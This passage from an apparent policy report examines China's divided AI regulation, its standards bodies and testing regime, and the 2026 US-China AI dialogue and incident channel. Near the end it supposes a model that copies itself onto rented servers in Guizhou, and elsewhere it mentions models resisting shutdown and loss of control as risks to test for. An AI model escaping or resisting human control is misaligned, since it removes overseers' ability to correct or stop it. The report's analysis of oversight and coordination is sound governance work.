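China's lack of an AI statute is a separate problem from fragmentation, and it would remain even if the CAC ran everything. It explains why the legal status of filing is unclear, why fines are low, and why there is no instruction to write standards for extreme risks. The EU also divides enforcement, so its advantage on extreme risks comes mainly from having written the duty to address them into law.

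The political system explains other differences better than fragmentation does. Much of China's safety testing covers political content because the Party wants to control that content, and a single AI regulator would have the same instructions. Official discretion and the late publication of some standards also reflect a system in which companies and the public have few ways to challenge a ministry. The same system makes it easier to issue a rule and its standard on the same day, as China did with labelling.

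Market position also affects how strict AI laws are. Most of the leading models on the European market come from abroad, so strict rules for them place a relatively small burden on European companies. China and South Korea want their own developers to catch up with American ones, and have been cautious about imposing duties that might slow those developers down. A Chinese AI law written with that aim could easily be as lenient on extreme risks as the Korean one.

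## Consequences for international coordination

A general Chinese AI law looks some way off, so for now other governments have to deal with existing Chinese bodies. They can write technical standards with these bodies, accept each other's test results, or hold government talks about extreme risks. Divided authority affects each option differently.

### Who speaks for China

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have run a joint committee on AI, SC 42, since 2017. Each participating country has one vote, and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) casts China's. Chinese ministries may disagree about a draft, but they need a single position by the time of the vote, so delegates from other countries don't have to know whose view prevailed.

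The experts behind that vote come from national committees. The AI subcommittee of TC28, China's information technology committee, follows SC 42. TC260 follows a different ISO/IEC committee, SC 27, which covers information security and privacy. TC260 therefore writes most of China's AI safety standards but does not normally prepare China's position on AI standards abroad. The two committees share a secretariat at CESI, which should limit the resulting coordination problems. TC260 also set up a study group on international cybersecurity standards in spring 2026. According to SESEC, the group will compare Chinese and international standards and help prepare Chinese proposals. Its chair, Lin Ning, works at CESI.

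MIIT leads China's participation in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. The ITU's members are governments, though companies and institutes can join its technical work.

| Forum | Who represents China | Where much of the expertise comes from |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC SC 42 (AI) | SAC | TC28's AI subcommittee; CESI |
| ISO/IEC SC 27 (security and privacy) | SAC | TC260 |
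| ITU | MIIT | CAICT, telecoms operators, equipment makers |

The CAC has no vote of its own in any of the three, although it can influence Chinese positions through TC260.

A Chinese company with a proposal on AI agents could take it to the ITU through MIIT or to ISO and IEC through the SAC. China Mobile, which leads the drafting of the mandatory agent standard, has drawn on ITU work and has also sent a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Foreign standards bodies may therefore have to follow the same Chinese proposal in several forums. This is a nuisance, but it isn't unique to China, since American and European companies also pick the forum that suits them.

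### SAMR's 78 international standards

At a press conference on 24 November 2026, SAMR said that China had led the development of 78 international standards on AI. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) gives the breakdown:

| Type | Number | Examples of subjects |
|---|---|---|
| General | 29 | Data governance, human-computer interaction, security and trustworthiness |
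| Sectoral | 49 | Smart cities, intelligent manufacturing |

SAMR did not define "led". In ISO and IEC, it would normally mean proposing the project and supplying the expert who manages the drafting. The proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and in a large committee at least five of them must offer experts. The finished draft needs the same two-thirds support, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it. A leading country has an advantage because it can choose the subject and write the first version, but it can't push through a text that many others oppose.

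The total is also hard to use as a measure of progress. SAMR gave no starting date and did not separate published standards from unfinished ones. The 2024 guidelines set a target of Chinese participation in at least 20 international AI standards by 2026. The total of 78 appears to far exceed that, but some of those standards may predate the target. There is also no figure for how many deal with safety.

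The sectoral standards, which 15 technical bodies developed under SAMR's coordination, suggest that dividing work by industry causes little trouble abroad. ISO and IEC also divide their work by industry, so a Chinese committee on factory equipment usually has an obvious counterpart. A single AI regulator would still have to send factory engineers to ISO and IEC meetings.

### Shared texts

SAMR also announced that China and several other countries had developed a guideline on the risks of generative AI, such as deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models with corrupted data. It described this as the first international standards proposal on governing generative AI. The guideline is still a proposal, and guidance documents normally contain recommendations that nobody can be certified against. But the choice of risks is sensible, because governments that disagree about political speech can still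 agree that deepfakes of officials are a problem.

China has already adopted the best-known international AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a recommended national standard, GB/T 45081-2024. The international standard, published in December 2023, requires an organisation to have a policy for managing AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, and keep checking and improving its work. Because the Chinese standard has the same text, auditors in Shenzhen and Munich can inspect companies against the same requirements.

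An auditor certifying a company against ISO/IEC 42001 would learn little about how safe its models are, because the standard leaves each organisation to decide what level of risk it accepts. Two certified companies could therefore make very different decisions about the same dangerous model. European standards committees are writing a separate quality management standard for the EU AI Act, partly because ISO/IEC 42001 is based on the organisation's own goals rather than on the harm to the public that the Act is meant to prevent.

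Some Chinese standards converge with foreign ones without any international agreement. SESEC reports that one of TC260's 2026 proposals, on the personal information of AI users, follows the EU's data protection law and AI Act, the American NIST framework and an ISO/IEC privacy standard. The proposal would let users opt out, within four clicks, of having their data used for training. A European company could probably meet much of it with systems it already has.

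World Trade Organization rules give other countries some influence over mandatory standards too. Members should base compulsory technical requirements on relevant international standards, including nearly finished ones, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. The drafters of China's mandatory agent standard have until late December 2027. If ISO and IEC had a nearly finished text on agents' logs or emergency shutdown by then, the drafters would have to give it serious consideration. But an international standard often takes about three years, so a project started now would probably be too late.

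### Foreign companies in TC260

Foreign companies can also influence Chinese standards by taking part in working groups. SESEC reports that the 89 members of WG9, TC260's working group on AI safety, include the Chinese subsidiaries of at least five foreign companies, among them Microsoft, Siemens and Fujifilm Business Innovation. These subsidiaries can see plans early and point out requirements that would be impossible to meet or conflict with rules elsewhere. They can also take part in debates such as the one over whether the agent standard should be mandatory, though SESEC does not say who raised concerns about it.

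Their influence has limits. If WG9 used the three-quarters rule for national committee votes, and every member voted, 23 would have to oppose a text to block it. The companies also represent themselves. Siemens has a commercial reason to want one set of test records that satisfies both Chinese and European authorities, but much less reason to raise the possibility of an AI system escaping human control. OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not offer their models in China, are not among the companies SESEC names.

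Membership of WG9 does not help much with sector standards either. A foreign carmaker has to follow the automotive committee and MIIT, and a maker of medical software has to follow the NMPA. This division costs companies money, and only large ones can pay for staff to attend all the meetings.

### What accepting a test would require

Governments already accept foreign test results for many ordinary products. Under a typical mutual recognition agreement, a laboratory in the exporting country tests a product against the importing country's rules. The two countries' rules can differ because the agreement covers only who may do the testing. China has had such an agreement with New Zealand for electrical goods since 2008.

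A more ambitious agreement would treat the two countries' own tests as equivalent. A Chinese developer could then show its filing results in Europe and skip the European test. For this to make sense, the tests would have to define the risk in the same way, use comparable methods and thresholds, and come from a tester that both sides trusted. GB/T 45654, the recommended standard behind the CAC's filing process, has little in common with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models on any of these:

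| Condition | Chinese filing under GB/T 45654 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of risk | 31 risks, most of them about content | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation |
| Method | Samples of the model's answers and training data | Evaluations chosen by the developer for each risk |
| Threshold | At least 90% of sampled answers pass | Risk levels set in advance by the developer |
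| Tester | The company, then CAC officials with their own questions | The company; the EU's AI Office can run its own tests |

If a Chinese chatbot passes with 930 acceptable answers out of 1,000, an official at the AI Office learns almost nothing about whether it could help someone grow a dangerous virus. Biological weapons are not on the Chinese list, so the company may not have asked the chatbot about them. A good score also doesn't show how the model behaves when it can use tools, or whether it would resist being shut down.

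The score could also be misleading. An accurate answer about a banned political subject may count as a failure in China, while a polite refusal passes. A European official would probably see nothing unsafe in the accurate answer and might object to the refusal. The CAC, in turn, would still have to test a European model itself, because the EU's evaluations contain nothing on core socialist values. A chatbot's pass in China would be no more informative to an American official worried about cyberattacks.

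Even where the lists overlap, the number of questions matters. The reference method in GB/T 45654 calls for at least 20 test questions on each of 14 risks. If a model handles all 20 correctly, its true failure rate on that risk could still be about 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that figure to 1% would take about 300 questions with no failures. For weapons, a foreign regulator might reasonably think 1% was still too high.

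### Who would do the testing?

National accreditation bodies build trust in laboratories by checking that they are competent to use a given method. An international arrangement, to which China's accreditation body belongs, helps other countries rely on those checks. But accreditation requires an agreed method, and none exists yet for testing loss of control, so no accreditation body in China or elsewhere could properly certify a laboratory to do it today.

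The Shanghai AI Laboratory has perhaps the strongest technical claim among Chinese institutions. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs WG9, and its OpenCompass platform compares models on hundreds of benchmarks. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the analyst Paul Triolo describes Zhou's plan to combine tests of capabilities, safety and agents in one continuous process. Triolo also sees a serious problem, because the laboratory builds its own advanced models, has commercial interests and government support, and might have to judge its competitors. There is little public evidence that it can demand access to another company's unreleased model.

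Divided authority also makes international coordination harder. CAICT's benchmark covers loss of control and dangerous misuse, but the CAC decides on developers' filings. A foreign government could therefore spend a year agreeing with CAICT on a test that no Chinese developer is required to pass.

A single Chinese regulator would still face nearly the same obstacles to international coordination. For example, neither China nor the United States has joined the 1958 United Nations agreement under which members accept each other's vehicle approvals. A Chinese carmaker therefore needs separate approval in Europe, and would still need it if China merged the bodies that regulate vehicles.

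Full recognition looks out of reach for general-purpose models, but shared tests look feasible. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin describes a proposal at the Shanghai conference for "interfaces" between different legal systems (Graylin et al.). Countries would keep their own rules but share a vocabulary for incidents, a format for reporting them and a set of tests. Several Chinese contacts also told Graylin, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

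The nuclear comparison is a bit too hopeful, because nuclear inspectors can measure uranium, while nobody has a reliable measure of how dangerous a model is, and a model is much easier to copy or hide. As a smaller project, two governments could agree on a shutdown test, run it on their own countries' models, and exchange the results for each type of behaviour. Neither government would have to accept the results in place of a domestic approval. Biological tests would be harder to share because a good set of questions can itself point to dangerous knowledge.

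### From safety institute to association

In 2024 the Chinese government had a chance to create an obvious counterpart for this kind of work. The Biden administration was preparing to hold the first meeting of an international network of government AI safety institutes that November. According to Sheehan, foreign experts told China that it would need its own institute to be considered for an invitation. Several leading Chinese scientists and policy experts then pressed the government to set one up.

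The bureaucracy debated the idea through the late summer and autumn, and parts of it reportedly competed to own the new body. The result was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing organisations that launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is not formally part of the government, though Sheehan and others were told that it comes under the NDRC.

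Singer and colleagues found that the association's main job was to represent China in international discussions about AI risk. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, and it uses a Tsinghua address and phone number. Some members test models, but the association did not appear to be designed to test them itself. A more surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, an MIIT body with little background in AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to provide support services or to advocate for the industry's growth.

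The network structure let the government avoid favouring one organisation over the others. Rivalry is a plausible reason for this choice, but so is flexibility. Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations, without comparable accounts of infighting.

Triolo thinks foreigners may have been wrong to look for a single Chinese institute. On this view, China has a network with a growing division of labour, in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory builds testing tools and institutes in Beijing work out which risks matter and why. This view is more persuasive about expertise than about authority, because experts can explain a risk to a foreign government without being able to stop a Chinese company from taking it. CnAISDA should help a foreign safety institute meet the right people, but an agreement with the association may not bind developers.

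### Which body for which subject

Official talks raise the same question of who can carry out an agreement. Sheehan's guide to the Chinese bureaucracy matches subjects to Chinese counterparts. The last column of the table combines Sheehan's assessments with some inference.

| Subject | Suggested counterpart | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing and standards for advanced models | CAC, with TC260 and CNCERT | Writes and enforces the rules; close to the top leadership | Little experience of technical talks with foreign officials |
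| AI policy as a whole | NDRC | Coordinates ministries; close ties to Vice Premier He Lifeng | Effect of its coordination is unclear |
| Where AI science is heading | Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises the leadership | Mostly indirect role in regulation |
| Industrial uses and their standards | MIIT | Technical institutes; sector standards | Does not decide CAC filings |
| International governance | Ministry of Foreign Affairs and the Party's foreign affairs commission | Experience of negotiation | Does not write domestic AI rules |

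According to Sheehan, the Chinese officials best placed to deal with Americans often lack power at home, and more powerful officials often lack the experience or the wish to talk to foreigners. One way around this is to send many bodies at once. At the first government dialogue on AI in 2024, the Chinese delegation came from the foreign ministry, the science ministry, the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and the Party's foreign affairs commission. The American delegation came from the National Security Council, the State Department and, as far as Sheehan recalls, the Commerce Department.

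The American lead has since changed as well, and in 2026 it is Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Neither Bessent nor his usual Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, runs a body that tests AI models.

### What the 2026 talks have produced

At their May summit in Beijing, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new AI dialogue. On 20 September, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. Stanciuc reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during that month's trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

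During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the governments formally established the dialogue, agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and announced a further exchange for November. Chinese officials had accepted the idea of a channel within a week of Bessent's proposal, which suggests that the leadership can get an agreement quickly when it wants one, without ministries blocking it.

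EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found in mid-November that neither government had yet publicly explained who would staff the channel, which incidents to report, or what should happen after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

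The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention this agreement, but reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. China may well have agreed to what Bessent described, since in 2024 Xi and President Biden endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. But without a shared text, neither side can easily hold the other to it.

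The two governments' public positions differ in other ways too. The American name and agenda in the table come from ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) and EconoTimes. The positions on global rules come from EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) and Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

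| Point | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Agenda | Checks on advanced models before release; human authority over important decisions | Risks and benefits, with no list of subjects |
| Military AI | Humans involved in all major decisions, by agreement | Not mentioned in the account of the Shenzhen meeting |
| Global rules | Trump opposes them | The United Nations should be the main channel |

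By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a separate November round. The leaders' meeting may have taken its place, or officials may have met without publicity. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The emphasis on human control is a little surprising. After the July conference, Graylin said proposals about loss of control were unlikely to get far with Chinese regulators, who cared more about content. He recommended starting with criminals' use of AI in cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. Xi has since raised human control with Trump directly. But officials may understand the phrase differently, and misuse by third parties is probably still the easier subject, because neither government has to admit that its own companies' models might be unsafe.

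### Several channels, or nobody in charge?

One small episode supports the view that China's many bodies confuse outsiders. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Wallstreetcn reported that the spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the "competent department" but didn't name it. She could have meant the commerce ministry, which had announced the first exchange, the NDRC, which Sheehan thought a logical leader, or the CAC, which runs the testing that Bessent wants to discuss. But Mao may have been avoiding the question before officials had settled the date, and a single ministry could have been just as unhelpful.

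The more serious worry is that international commitments will be diluted, because each body can promise only what it controls. If the CAC agreed to test public chatbots for help with cyberattacks, the promise would not apply to a model that a company used only internally, since the filing rules do not cover it. If the foreign ministry made a broader promise, the CAC, MIIT and perhaps the security ministries would have to turn it into requirements, and each could interpret it narrowly.

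An emergency would strain the arrangement much more. If an American company discovered that one of its models had copied itself onto rented servers in Guizhou, CNCERT could help trace the intrusion, MIIT could contact the network's operators, and the police could seize the machines. Whoever received the American alert would need to reach all three within hours, possibly at night. If the alert concerned a Chinese company's unreleased model, it is unclear which of them could order the company to stop.

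CNCERT would be a reasonable host for the channel because it already coordinates responses to cyberattacks, sits under the CAC, and helped write TC260's AI safety framework. The United States would face the same problem, since the Treasury can't shut down a model either. Naming a duty office on each side and holding a practice alert would improve safety more than another joint statement about human control.

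Outside emergencies, having many bodies is often an advantage. After the 2024 government dialogue, more than two years passed before the next one. In that time, CnAISDA was formed, WG9 admitted American and European companies, and Chinese experts kept working in ISO and IEC. If one ministry had been responsible for all of this, a diplomatic quarrel could have ended all contact at once. Separate channels also let each side start with the people who understand a problem. For example, an engineer who wants to compare shutdown tests will make more progress with the Shanghai AI Laboratory than with the commerce ministry.

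The channels are useful only if they are connected. A method that works in an exchange between laboratories still has to get to WG9, and warnings sent to CNCERT have to reach the people who can act on them. Foreign governments can help by inviting the CAC or one of its bodies to technical talks, even when another ministry leads the delegation.

### How much is geopolitics?

Most of the political limits would remain even if China had a single AI regulator. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent argued that an American lead was the best defence against what he called "dangerous" Chinese models. The same week, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. Mao Ning objected to "closed and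 exclusive" circles, China News Service reported.

Chinese experts told Graylin that they were willing to cooperate but doubted the United States would keep its side of an agreement. Some also argued that chip restrictions left Chinese laboratories with too little computing power for safety tests. These experts have other reasons to want the restrictions lifted, but a company short of chips may indeed cut testing before training. Graylin's most basic objection to a technical agreement was that the United States lacked both officials organized to carry it out and a political coalition to sustain it.

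International institutions are also dividing along political lines. In July 2026, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and has no major Western democracy as a member. Foreign minister Wang Yi signed for China. A country can help found such an organisation with one signature, however many ministries regulate AI at home. According to Graylin and colleagues, the organisation plans to focus on training and on access to AI for developing countries.

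Geopolitics explains less about the missing tests. American chip policy is not why TC260 left biological questions out of GB/T 45654, and better relations would not by themselves make a test of political content useful to a European regulator. Geopolitics also does not explain why the incident channel has no public threshold, since even hostile governments have reason to agree on one. The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea in 1972, while each had missiles aimed at the other. However, their navies already had clear chains of command, and China and the United States have yet to show which bodies would fill the navies' role for AI.
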